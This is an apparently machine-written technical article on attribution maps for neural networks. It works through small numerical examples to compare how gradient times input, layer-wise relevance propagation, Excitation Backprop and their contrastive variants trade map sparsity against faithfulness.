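# Sparsity and faithfulness in winner-take-all and contrastive attribution methods for neural networks

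## Attribution maps, sparsity and faithfulness

An attribution map gives each element of a neural network's input a score that estimates how much that element contributed to a chosen output. For an image classifier, the elements are usually pixels. For a network that classifies molecules, they are atoms, which the network treats as nodes of a graph, and for a language model, they are tokens, which are words and word fragments. Researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap over the input and use them to find out, for example, whether a classifier that labels a photograph "boat" relied on the boat or on the surrounding water.

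Methods for computing these maps differ in how many elements they highlight. Winner-take-all methods such as Excitation Backprop send credit back through the network along positive connections only. Contrastive methods then subtract the evidence for a contrast class, such as another label the network could have given, which leaves small, sharp maps. A map is sparse if it concentrates its total score on few elements, but this doesn't guarantee that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computed, and a faithful map need not be sparse.

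### From a network to a map

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its learned weights, adds up the results, usually with a constant called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to get its activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In the notation of *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020), layer l computes hₗ = [Wₗhₗ₋₁]⁺, where hₗ₋₁ holds the activations of the layer below, Wₗ holds the weights (with the biases folded in), and the plus sign stands for the ReLU. The last layer gives each class a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the probabilities depend only on the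 differences between logits.

A small network illustrates the task of an attribution method. It has two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and no biases. One hidden neuron computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3, and another computes b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1. The logit for "cat" is 2a − b = 5 and the logit for "dog" is a = 3, so softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.88. An attribution map for "cat" assigns one number to each input.

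The most direct candidate is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as each input increases slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient by passing derivatives down from the logit, multiplying them by the weights and stopping at any ReLU whose output is zero. Both hidden neurons are active here, so near this input the cat logit equals x₁ + 3x₂ and the gradient is (1, 3).

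A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ greatly from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a linear model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is larger for the second investment, but a person who puts 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second will get 10,500 from the first and only 1,000 from the second. Gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by its input, gives exactly these amounts. It keeps the sign of the result, so an element can count for or against a class, and it is the simplest signed baseline for judging more elaborate methods. For the cat logit it gives (2, 3), and these scores add up to the logit, 5. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019)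 states the general result that gradient times input always sums to the output in a ReLU network without biases.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, sends a different quantity backwards. Relevance starts at the top as the logit. The method then divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum, and adds up the shares that each lower neuron receives. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and a weight wᵢₖ to neuron k above it, its share of k's relevance Rₖ is

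Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where h runs over all the inputs of k. In the example, the logit of 5 consists of 6 from a and −1 from b, so these are their relevances. The inputs contributed to a in the ratio 2 to 1 and receive 4 and 2. They contributed 2 and −1 to b, whose relevance is −1, and so receive −2 and 1. The totals are 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, the same as gradient times input. The agreement is general: *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives a proof for piecewise linear activations, and Ancona and colleagues prove it for ReLU networks under the epsilon rule, a version of LRP that adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero.

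Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer (5, then 6 − 1, then 2 + 3). This property, called conservation, lets a reader treat each score as an input's share of the prediction, although biases and stabilising constants absorb some relevance in practice (*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, 2019). Conservation is a weak guarantee, since many different maps satisfy it and some of them are meaningless, as Bach and colleagues themselves showed. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares add up to the score, but every input takes the sign of the prediction, so evidence against the class appears as evidence for it.

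The attribution therefore depends on the rule for dividing relevance. Suppose the rule counts only positive contributions. All 5 units now go to a, since b counted against "cat", and the rule divides them 2 to 1 between a's inputs, giving about 3.33 to x₁ and 1.67 to x₂. Relevance still sums to 5, but the ranking has reversed because the rule leaves out the help x₂ gave by reducing b. Excitation Backprop uses this positive-only rule, as Sixt and colleagues note.

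Such disagreement is common in practice. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, as cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Sarpong and Commey trace such conflicts to the assumptions built into each method and conclude that no method is free of them.

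### Why people want sparse maps, and how they measure sparsity

People have limited patience for long explanations. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, give the example of a loan decision that customers, data scientists and regulators want explained in simple terms, which a map can do only if irrelevant and weakly relevant features score close to zero. For images, the usual complaint is noise, as gradient maps tend to scatter speckles over the background. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019) mention this weakness in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* before turning to alternatives.

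The simplest measure of sparsity is the share of elements whose score is at or below some threshold. In a map with the scores (0.75, 0.25, 0), one of the three elements counts as negligible at a threshold of 0.1, and two do at 0.3. Hurley and Rickard (2008) object to this dependence on an arbitrary cut-off in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. Multiplying all the scores by ten can also change the share, so maps need a common scale before they are compared. Some authors instead count the elements above the threshold, so a lower number means a sparser map. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Gender Bias in Explainability* and also report the Gini index.

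The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. For n non-negative scores in ascending order, s₁ to sₙ, with total S, it is

G = 1 − 2 × Σₖ (sₖ / S) × (n − k + 0.5) / n.

For signed maps, researchers take absolute values before computing the Gini index. The index is 0 when all elements have the same score. It reaches 1 − 1/n when only one element has a nonzero score, which is 0.67 for three elements and practically 1 for an image with thousands of pixels. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six properties and found that only the Gini index satisfied all six. Moving some of a large score's excess to a smaller score lowers the index, as does adding the same amount to every score. Doubling all the scores or repeating the whole list leaves it unchanged. The index rises when one score grows far beyond the rest or when zeros are added to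 the list.

For the map (0.75, 0.25, 0), the ascending shares are 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and their weights are 2.5/3, 1.5/3 and 0.5/3. The products add up to 0.25, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. Squaring every score gives the map (0.5625, 0.0625, 0), with shares of 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and raises G to 0.60. Squaring doesn't change the order of the elements, so a deletion test that removes elements from the highest score down and records how the output changes would give the same result for both maps. Anyone can make a map sparser this way without using the network, so a high Gini index alone is not evidence of faithfulness.

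Recent work therefore scores sparsity and faithfulness separately, as *H-Sets* (2026) does for image classifiers, and the two scores need not change together. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) removed growing fractions of the smallest weights from an image network, fine-tuning it after each round. They made maps with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one and multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs. The maps were sparsest with about 20% of the weights removed. Their faithfulness score had hardly changed by then, and it peaked at 50 to 70%. Because the study compares differently pruned networks, it does not show what happens when a method makes the map of one fixed network sparser.

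### Faithfulness, plausibility, localisation and class sensitivity

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. They consider a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with its explanation and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model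 reached its output. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people don't know how the model reasoned and would not need the explanation if they did.

Localisation measures how well a map overlaps the object that a label names, using outlines or boxes drawn by people. Good localisation does not establish faithfulness. Overlap with human annotations is a standard measure of plausibility, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains for text. In *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks*, Bandyopadhyay, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) list object localisation as a test of interpretability and treat faithfulness separately. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a map that neatly outlines the boat scores well on localisation but is unfaithful, while a faithful map scores badly because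 it highlights the water.

Class sensitivity, meaning whether the map changes when one explains a different output, is more closely linked to faithfulness. The logits for "cat" and "dog" differ only through the weights of the last layer, and Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that ignores this layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully. A map that stays the same for every class is therefore suspect, unless the classes rest on the same evidence. But class sensitivity does not show that a method is faithful, because a method that drew a new random map for each class would also be highly class-sensitive.

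Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. One widely used proxy is fidelity, the change in the output after removing the highlighted elements. In the two-input network, setting x₁ to zero lowers the cat logit from 5 to 2, and so does setting x₂ to zero. Removal therefore ranks the inputs equally, whereas gradient times input ranks x₂ first and the positive-only rule ranks x₁ first. The scores differ because the inputs act jointly, since neuron b switches off without x₁. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a linearity assumption behind heatmaps and removal tests, namely that different parts of the input contribute independently, but they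 do not endorse it.

They also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information, and someone can always find an input where it is wrong. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues similarly argue that the only fully faithful account of a network would be the whole network, which nobody could read.

### When a sparse map misleads

A map can be sparse because it leaves out features the network relied on. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives a black pixel a score of zero even if the network relied on its being black, because the method multiplies by the difference between pixel and baseline. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the reasonable assumption that maps explaining why a network chose one class over another should be sparser than ordinary maps, since only the distinguishing features should remain. Zero-baseline Integrated Gradients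 scored well for sparsity on the Gini index in that paper, which suggests that the method may have done so by wrongly hiding some key features. A map can also be sparse because of how its scores are calculated. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-rule LRP failed to produce meaningful maps in networks with sigmoid or softplus units in place of ReLUs. They suspected that the rule was dividing by very small sums, which would inflate a few scores enough to dominate the map.

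The two-input network is a small example of the same problem. Its positive-only map is sparser than its gradient times input map, with a Gini index of 0.17 against 0.10, but only because the positive-only rule ignores neuron b, which was part of the computation. In a large image network, the discarded scores might instead be background speckle, and the heatmap would look equally tidy. A sparser map therefore doesn't show whether the method removed noise or part of the model's computation. The evidence on this question comes from mathematical analysis of the propagation rules, experiments that randomise a network's weights or change the explained class, localisation and deletion tests, studies that score sparsity and faithfulness together, and case studies of errors by language models.

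## How probabilistic winner-take-all propagation assigns relevance

Excitation Backprop (EB) grew out of research on human and primate vision. In *Modeling visual attention via selective tuning*, Tsotsos, Culhane and colleagues (1995) proposed a model of how a visual system attends to one item in a crowded scene. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) adapted the idea to image classifiers in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Both methods work down from the top of a network and identify the neurons in each layer that contributed most to the activity above. EB assigns each neuron a probability instead of simply selecting or rejecting it, as Selective Tuning does.

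### From a single winner to a probability

Selective Tuning assumes a pyramid of layers in which each unit responds to a patch of the layer below. An item in view activates every unit whose patch covers it, so the activity spreads as it moves up, and a strong response at the top no longer shows exactly where the item is. *Attending to visual motion* (Tsotsos, Liu and colleagues, 2005) describes how the model recovers the location. A competition across the top layer first finds the strongest response. The winner's direct inputs then compete with each other, and the model inhibits the connections that do not contribute to the winner. Repeating this layer by layer traces the response back to its origin in the image.

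The winner is usually a region rather than a single point, because one unit inhibits another only if its response exceeds the other's by more than a threshold. With responses of 10, 9.5 and 6 and a threshold of 1, the first two units stay active and the third falls to zero. Each connection is finally either open or closed, so the map is binary.

Zhang and colleagues wanted soft maps because a binary map cannot record subtle differences between the evidence for two classes, and their contrastive method depends on such differences. They therefore replaced the competition with a random draw. The user first chooses a probability distribution over the output units, usually by giving the class of interest a probability of 1. One then draws a winner from the output units, another from that winner's inputs, and so on down the network. If neuron k has just won, the chance that its input i wins next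 is the conditional winning probability

P(i | k) = aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ⁺,

where aᵢ is the activation of i, wᵢₖ⁺ is the weight from i to k with negative values set to zero, and h runs over all the inputs of k. An input has a good chance of winning if it is strongly active and has a large positive weight to k. An input with a negative weight never wins. If k has no active input with a positive weight, the denominator is zero, and Zhang and colleagues set all the probabilities to zero, which ends the draw at k.

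A neuron's score is its marginal winning probability, the overall chance that the draw passes through it. The draw can arrive from any neuron above, so

P(i) = Σₖ P(i | k) × P(k).

This formula gives the exact probabilities one layer at a time, so no sampling is needed. The probabilities describe the imaginary draw, which the network doesn't use to compute its output, and a score of 0.75 doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that an input caused the prediction.

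The draw is an absorbing Markov chain, a random walk that moves between states with fixed probabilities until it reaches a state it cannot leave. Here the states are neurons, and the walk ends in the bottom layer. Let the matrix Q hold the step probabilities between all neurons above that layer. Its n-th power then holds the probabilities of getting from one neuron to another in exactly n steps, and the sum of the powers is the chain's fundamental matrix,

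N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of N is the expected number of visits to one neuron by a walker who starts at another. A feedforward network has no loops, so the walker visits a neuron at most once, and the expected number of visits equals the probability of a visit.

The scores are therefore linear in the starting distribution, which is the most useful property in practice. Splitting the starting probability evenly between two classes gives the average of their maps, and one backward pass can compute any weighted combination of maps. Contrastive EB uses this linearity to subtract one map from another.

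### A three-input example

A network with three inputs and two classes is enough to show the rule at work. All three inputs equal 1, and the network computes

h₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ = 4

h₂ = 3x₁ + x₃ = 4

A = h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 1 = 3

B = −0.5h₁ + h₂ = 2.

The hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ are ReLUs, but both sums are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing here. The network predicts class A because A has the larger logit.

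To explain class A, the walker starts at A. Only h₁ has a positive weight to A, so the walker moves to h₁. Of the 4 units that h₁ received, x₁ contributed 3 and x₂ contributed 1, so their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The walker could reach x₃ only through h₂, so x₃ gets zero. For class B, the walk goes through h₂ and ends at x₁ or x₃.

For comparison, gradient times input keeps the negative weights. Substituting the hidden neurons into the first and second logits gives A = 1.5x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃ + 1 and B = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + x₃.

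| Map | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB for A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| EB for B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times input for A | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input for B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

EB omits the evidence against A. Setting x₃ to zero would raise the logit of A from 3 to 3.5, but the EB map gives x₃ the same score as an input that has no effect on the network. EB also overstates the contribution of x₁ relative to x₂. Through h₁, x₁ adds 3 units to A, but it also excites h₂, which subtracts 1.5. The true ratio of their contributions is therefore 1.5 to 1, while EB gives 3 to 1.

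Leaving out the path through h₂ also raises the map's Gini index, from 0.22 for the absolute values of gradient times input to 0.50.

### The algorithm, layer by layer

Zhang and colleagues compute a layer's scores in five steps. The numbers below are for class A's walk from the hidden neurons, whose winning probabilities are (1, 0), down to the inputs.

1. Set the layer's negative weights to zero. This layer has none.
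2. Run the layer forward with these weights and no bias, to get the total positive input of each upper neuron: (4, 4).
3. Divide each upper neuron's winning probability by that total: (0.25, 0).
4. Send the results back down through the same weights, as backpropagation does with gradients: (0.75, 0.25, 0).
5. Multiply by the activations of the lower neurons. These all equal 1 here, so the result stays (0.75, 0.25, 0).

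The second and fourth steps are standard operations in neural network software, so the method is fast and needs no retraining or changes to the network.

The steps apply directly to fully connected and convolutional layers. They also cover average pooling, since a mean is a weighted sum with equal positive weights. The pooled inputs share the probability in proportion to their activations. Probability passes through a ReLU unchanged because each ReLU has only one input. A ReLU whose output is zero receives no probability, because its zero activation makes its conditional winning probability zero. EB ignores the scaling in local response normalisation, a layer in some older networks that rescales each neuron according to its neighbours' activity.

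Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in a group, and EB assigns all the probability to the neuron that supplied it. This step is deterministic and can make the map change abruptly. If two neurons in a group have activations of 2.0 and 1.9, the first receives all the probability, but a slight change in the image could shift it all to the second. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, recommend dividing relevance in proportion to the activations at such layers, so that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical maps. In this example the shares would be about 0.51 and 0.49. However, the proportional rule also gives relevance to a neuron whose activation the network discarded.

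The walk normally stops before it reaches the pixels. Image networks often subtract the average colour from each pixel, which makes some inputs negative, and the formula cannot turn negative activations into probabilities. Zhang and colleagues stop at an intermediate layer, add up the scores of all the neurons at each position and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image. Lower layers give finer maps because each neuron covers a smaller area of the image. The choice of layer therefore affects how concentrated a map looks, and Zhang and colleagues chose a different layer for each network by testing on held-out images.

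### Assumptions about the neurons

The method makes two assumptions about a neuron's response. The first is that the response is never negative, which ReLU networks satisfy by construction. This assumption keeps the probabilities valid. It also means that an input with a negative weight can only reduce the activity of the neuron above, which is the reason Zhang and colleagues give for excluding such inputs.

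The second assumption is that a neuron detects some visual feature and responds more strongly when the detection is more confident. Without it, a large activation would not necessarily be strong evidence that the feature is present. Zhang and colleagues support the assumption with earlier studies in which neurons in lower layers responded to edges and colours and those in higher layers to objects and body parts. The assumption generalises from these observations, so it may fail for particular neurons even where the first assumption holds.

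Some activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which ranges from −1 to 1, produce negative values but have a lower limit. For these functions, Zhang and colleagues shift all the activations so that the lowest possible value becomes zero. Their formula adds the minimum value itself, which would make tanh activations more negative. It works only if one adds the minimum's absolute value, which is 1 for tanh. The shift also reduces sparsity. A tanh neuron with an output of zero contributes nothing to the layer above, but after the shift it has a value of 1 and receives a share of the probability through every positive weight.

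Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017), in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, extended EB to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. They replaced the tanh functions with ReLUs and reported similar performance on recognising actions in videos and on captioning them. Their method passes the probabilities back through the time steps, rescales them to sum to 1 over all frames and neurons together, and then continues into the image network that processed each frame. The scores show both when and where the evidence appeared, but they explain the modified network, not the original with tanh.

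### The same rule under other names

EB shares its positive-only rule with LRP. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, derive it from the alpha-beta rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. For non-negative activations, that rule is

Rᵢ = Σₖ (α × aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ⁺ − β × aᵢwᵢₖ⁻ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ⁻) × Rₖ,

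where w⁻ keeps only the negative weights. Choosing α − β = 1 ensures conservation. With α = 1 and β = 0, the second term disappears and the rest is EB's formula, with relevance in place of probability. This special case has the name LRP-α₁β₀ and is identical to the z-plus rule. Software can therefore use the same code for all of them, as Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, does in an example.

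The resulting maps can still differ in scale. LRP starts from the logit, so its map for class A is 3 times the EB map, or (2.25, 0.75, 0). EB starts from a probability of 1 whatever the logit is, so a class to which the network assigns a very low probability gets a map with the same total as the predicted class. The EB map alone therefore doesn't show how high the network scored the class.

Biases can also make the two methods differ. In the alpha-beta rule as Bach and colleagues originally published it, positive biases count as contributions and absorb relevance. Class A's bias of 1 would then take a fifth of the relevance, since h₁ contributes 4, leaving a map of (1.8, 0.6, 0). The proportions between the inputs stay the same because this bias is on the output, where the walk begins. A positive bias on one hidden neuron but not on another would change them, so the two methods agree exactly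 only when the LRP rule leaves out positive biases or the network has none.

Deep Taylor decomposition derives the z-plus rule by comparing each neuron's inputs with a reference point at which its output is zero. Montavon, Samek and Müller explain that one finds this point by reducing the inputs with positive weights while holding the others fixed. In the three-input network, h₂ stays at 4 while h₁ falls from 4 to 1, which lowers the logit of A from 3 to 0. Because only h₁ changes, it receives all 3 units of relevance and h₂ receives none. The derivation thus shows that the rule treats inhibition as a fixed background for the positive inputs.

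This derivation gives the rule some mathematical support, but it assumes that biases are zero or negative, since a neuron with a positive bias might stay active even with all its positive inputs switched off. (Class A has a positive bias and still reaches zero, because the inhibition from h₂ outweighs the bias.) Below the top layer, the decomposition is only approximate, because the derivation treats a factor that varies slightly with the activations as constant.

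The gamma rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing relevance, and *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that it becomes the z-plus rule as γ grows without limit. Without the bias, h₁ and h₂ contribute 4 and −2 to class A. Their shares of the relevance are 2 and −1 when γ is 0, which is the signed rule behind gradient times input. The shares are about 1.33 and −0.33 when γ is 1, and they approach 1 and 0 as γ increases. A user who wants to keep part of the inhibition can therefore choose an intermediate value of γ.

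The z-plus rule is convenient because it has no such value to tune and needs no stabilising constant, as Arras and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They also report that alpha-beta and gamma rules have proved more suitable for convolutional image networks, while the epsilon rule, which keeps negative contributions, has worked well for language.

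### Where the sparsity comes from

An input's EB score is a sum over every path to it from the explained output. Each path contributes the product of the conditional winning probabilities along it. These products are never negative, so paths cannot cancel each other, and an input scores exactly zero only if every path to it is blocked. A path is blocked by an inactive neuron, a negative weight or a max-pooling group in which another neuron had the largest activation.

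The inactive neurons and the pooling choices are part of the network's own computation for that image. A ReLU with an output of zero passed nothing upwards, and neither did the losers in a pooling group, so it is reasonable to give them no credit for the output. The sparsity of a map therefore also depends on the network. Samek and colleagues found that the LRP map of an animal image was much sparser for GoogleNet, which focused on the animal's face, than for the older CaffeNet, and they saw the same pattern in many animal images. Negative biases also make maps sparser, because they make more neurons inactive.

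Blocking the negative weights is different because these connections were active when the network computed its output. In the three-input network, x₃ receives zero relevance only because of this step.

Even with all these blocks, positive-only propagation does not guarantee a sparse map. In a deep network with many connections, most active regions have at least one open path to the output and so receive a small positive score. Montavon, Samek and Müller warn that fully connected layers tend to spread relevance over too many neurons. They recommend α = 2 and β = 1 if maps from the z-plus rule look too diffuse, because experiments on image classifiers showed that a non-zero β, which brings back some of the negative evidence, makes maps sparser. This is probably because negative shares cancel part of the positive scores where the two overlap.

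The deterministic approach produces far fewer active neurons. Biparva and Tsotsos (2017) applied Selective Tuning to modern image networks in *STNet*. At each neuron, STNet keeps the largest positive contributions, and only as many as are needed to outweigh the negative ones. In convolutional layers it then keeps a single connected region. It divides the neuron's credit among the remaining contributions in proportion to their size. On average, less than 0.3% of the top-down network was active. STNet located objects in ImageNet photographs about as well as EB, with an error rate of 38.6% against 38.7% on GoogleNet, so most of the small scores in an EB map seem unnecessary for drawing a box around an object.

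### What the positive-only rule leaves out

Inhibition affects an EB map indirectly. A hidden neuron's activation already includes the effect of its negative inputs, so a neuron that they suppressed has a smaller chance of winning, or none. The method cannot show which inputs suppressed it.

Because EB ignores negative weights, its map can stay the same when the prediction changes. Suppose the weight from h₂ to A in the three-input network were −0.9 instead of −0.5. The logit of A would fall from 3 to 1.4, below class B's logit of 2, so the network would predict B. The EB map for A would still be (0.75, 0.25, 0).

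The omission makes more sense given that Zhang and colleagues wanted maps that locate objects, a goal they describe as going beyond explaining a classifier's decision. A part of the image that counts against "elephant" is seldom where the elephant is, so leaving it out does little harm when the task is to locate the elephant. The omission matters more when someone uses the same map to find out why the network chose one class over another.

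In the three-input network, x₁ receives the highest score in the maps for both classes. But it adds 1.5 to each logit, so it doesn't favour A over B. That choice depends on x₂ and x₃, which together receive only a quarter of the score in either map. This problem can be worse in deeper networks, since Sixt and colleagues show that positive-only maps for different classes tend to become more alike as layers are added.

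## How contrastive methods subtract the evidence for other classes

Contrastive methods remove evidence that classes share, such as the contribution of x₁ in the three-input network, by comparing the explained class with a contrast class. They differ in which contrast class they use, how heavily they weight it and how they handle the resulting negative scores.

### From "why A" to "why A rather than B"

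Adding a contrast class changes the question an explanation answers. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that recognises a spoonbill, a wading bird. The shape and colour of its body answer "why spoonbill?", but the answer to "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" is its neck, because a flamingo has a longer, S-shaped one. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) cites earlier work arguing that people who ask the first kind of question usually mean the second.

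In the three-input network, the plain question is about the logit of A, and the contrastive question is about A's lead over B:

A − B = 1.5h₁ − 1.5h₂ + 1 = 1.5x₂ − 1.5x₃ + 1.

The input x₁ cancels out, so setting it to zero leaves the lead at 1. Setting x₂ to zero changes the lead to −0.5, so the network would predict B. Gradient times input gives (0, 1.5, −1.5) for the lead and (1.5, 1, −0.5) for A alone. Both maps are correct, but the first explains A's lead over B and the second explains A's own score. An input missing from a contrastive map may still have contributed to A's score, as x₁ did here.

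Wang and Wang have a good argument for explaining the difference between the logits. Suppose we add 10x₁ to both logits, which raises A to 13 and B to 12. The difference stays the same, so the probabilities do too. But the gradient times input score of x₁ for A rises from 1.5 to 11.5, while its score for the difference stays at zero. An ordinary map can therefore change greatly when the classification doesn't change. The argument applies to explanations of a predicted label. If the logit itself is of interest, as in regression, there is nothing to contrast it with.

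The attribution map also depends on the contrast class. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 999 possible contrasts. Prabhushankar and colleagues found that for most of them, such as "golf ball" or "minibus", the map highlights the dog's face. For "boxer", a similar breed, it highlights the snout. They made these maps with Grad-CAM, which multiplies each feature map in a late layer by its average gradient and adds up the results. They used the gradient of a loss that compares the prediction with the contrast class, in place of the usual gradient of a logit. The user has to name the contrast class, whereas most other contrastive methods choose it automatically.

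### Contrastive EB: a negated copy of the class

In contrastive EB (c-EB), Zhang and colleagues copy each output unit and reverse the sign of the copy's input weights. If the unit detects elephants, the copy stands for "non-elephant". They then subtract the copy's EB map from the map for the class itself. This method does not use any of the network's other classes.

Class A has a weight of 1 from h₁ and −0.5 from h₂, so "not A" has weights of −1 and 0.5. Its walk can only go to h₂, and from there to x₁ with a probability of 0.75 or to x₃ with a probability of 0.25. The subtraction gives

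(0.75, 0.25, 0) − (0.75, 0, 0.25) = (0, 0.25, −0.25).

Finally, c-EB sets negative scores to zero, which leaves (0, 0.25, 0). The Gini index rises from 0.50 for the EB map to 0.67, the maximum for three inputs.

The method needs only one backward pass through most of the network because EB is linear in its starting signal. Write P₀ for the starting distribution over the outputs, P₁ for the matrix of conditional winning probabilities from the outputs to the layer below, and P₂, P₃ and so on for the matrices further down. Negating the output weights changes P₁ to another matrix, P̄₁, but leaves the lower matrices as they were. Therefore

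P₀P₁P₂…Pₙ₋₁ − P₀P̄₁P₂…Pₙ₋₁ = P₀(P₁ − P̄₁)P₂…Pₙ₋₁.

One can subtract the "not A" signal from the A signal just below the output and pass the difference down. In the example, the signals at the hidden neurons are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for "not A", so the difference is (1, −1). Neuron h₁ passes 0.75 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂, while h₂ passes −0.75 to x₁ and −0.25 to x₃. Truncation must come at the end, because setting the −1 at h₂ to zero immediately would leave (1, 0) and produce the ordinary EB map.

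The cancellation of x₁ depends on normalisation, the division that makes each neuron's conditional winning probabilities add up to 1. Without it, the same procedure gives (6, 4, −2), which is proportional to gradient times input for A. x₁ then has the highest score because A's positive weight is twice as strong as its negative one. Normalisation removes that difference in strength, so c-EB gives equal weight to the evidence for and against A. x₁ adds 1.5 to the logit of A, so a score of zero misstates its effect on that logit. Zero does match x₁'s effect on A's lead over B, but only because of how this network is built, since c-EB never used B's weights.

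Normalisation makes c-EB considerably better at locating objects. Zhang and colleagues tested a GoogleNet classifier on photographs with small objects and distractors, and counted how often the highest point of the map fell on the named object. It did so 72% of the time for c-EB, 42% for c-EB without normalisation, and 60% for ordinary EB. Computing the two maps without normalisation and rescaling them just before subtraction gave 58%.

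A negated copy adds information only if the method discards negative evidence. With gradient times input, the map for "not A" is the map for A with the signs reversed, so subtracting it doubles every score. With maps of the gradient's absolute value, the maps for A and "not A" are identical, so their difference is zero everywhere, as Zhang and colleagues note. In EB, the copy restores negative weights that the positive-only rule left out, but only in the last layer. Sixt and colleagues find that this increases class sensitivity without solving the underlying problem in the layers below.

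Adding a third class shows the limits of the negated copy. Let C = h₁ − 10 = −6, so softmax gives A a probability of about 0.731, B about 0.269 and C less than 0.0001. The c-EB map for A stays the same because A's weights haven't changed. C has no negative weights, so its negated copy has no positive weights and gets an empty map. Subtracting that map leaves C's EB map, (0.75, 0.25, 0), unchanged, even though A and B are both far more probable.

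### Contrastive LRP: equal penalties for all other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that LRP highlighted both animals in a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, whichever of the two they explained. They observed that strong edges receive high relevance for every class, but pixels that are specific to a class receive more relevance in its own map than in the others. Contrastive LRP therefore computes

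max(0, R − R_dual),

where R is the LRP map for the target class and R_dual is the map for a contrast class. It uses the z-plus rule except in the first layer, where a different rule handles negative pixel values. The maps therefore extend down to individual pixels, unlike most EB maps.

Gu and colleagues propose two contrast classes. One is a negated copy of the target class, as in c-EB. The other is the set of all other classes, which split the target's logit equally as their starting relevance. In both cases R and R_dual start with the same total, and conservation keeps the totals equal. Gu and colleagues can therefore subtract R_dual from R without first rescaling each map by its highest value, which might come from a single noisy pixel.

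With only A and B in the network, both versions give (0, 0.75, −0.75) before truncation, which is the c-EB result multiplied by A's logit of 3. Adding C changes the equal-shares version because B and C now start with 1.5 each, and C's relevance goes through h₁, which sends 0.375 to x₂. The score of x₂ falls from 0.75 to 0.375, or from 0.25 to 0.125 per unit of target score. With nine classes like C instead of one, the score per unit would fall to 0.025. These classes would account for most of the penalty even though the network gives them almost no probability.

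Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to equal penalties for this reason. In their example, a hidden neuron is strongly connected to the target class but also contributes to two others. The two penalties together reduce its relevance to zero, and the remaining relevance goes to the wrong input.

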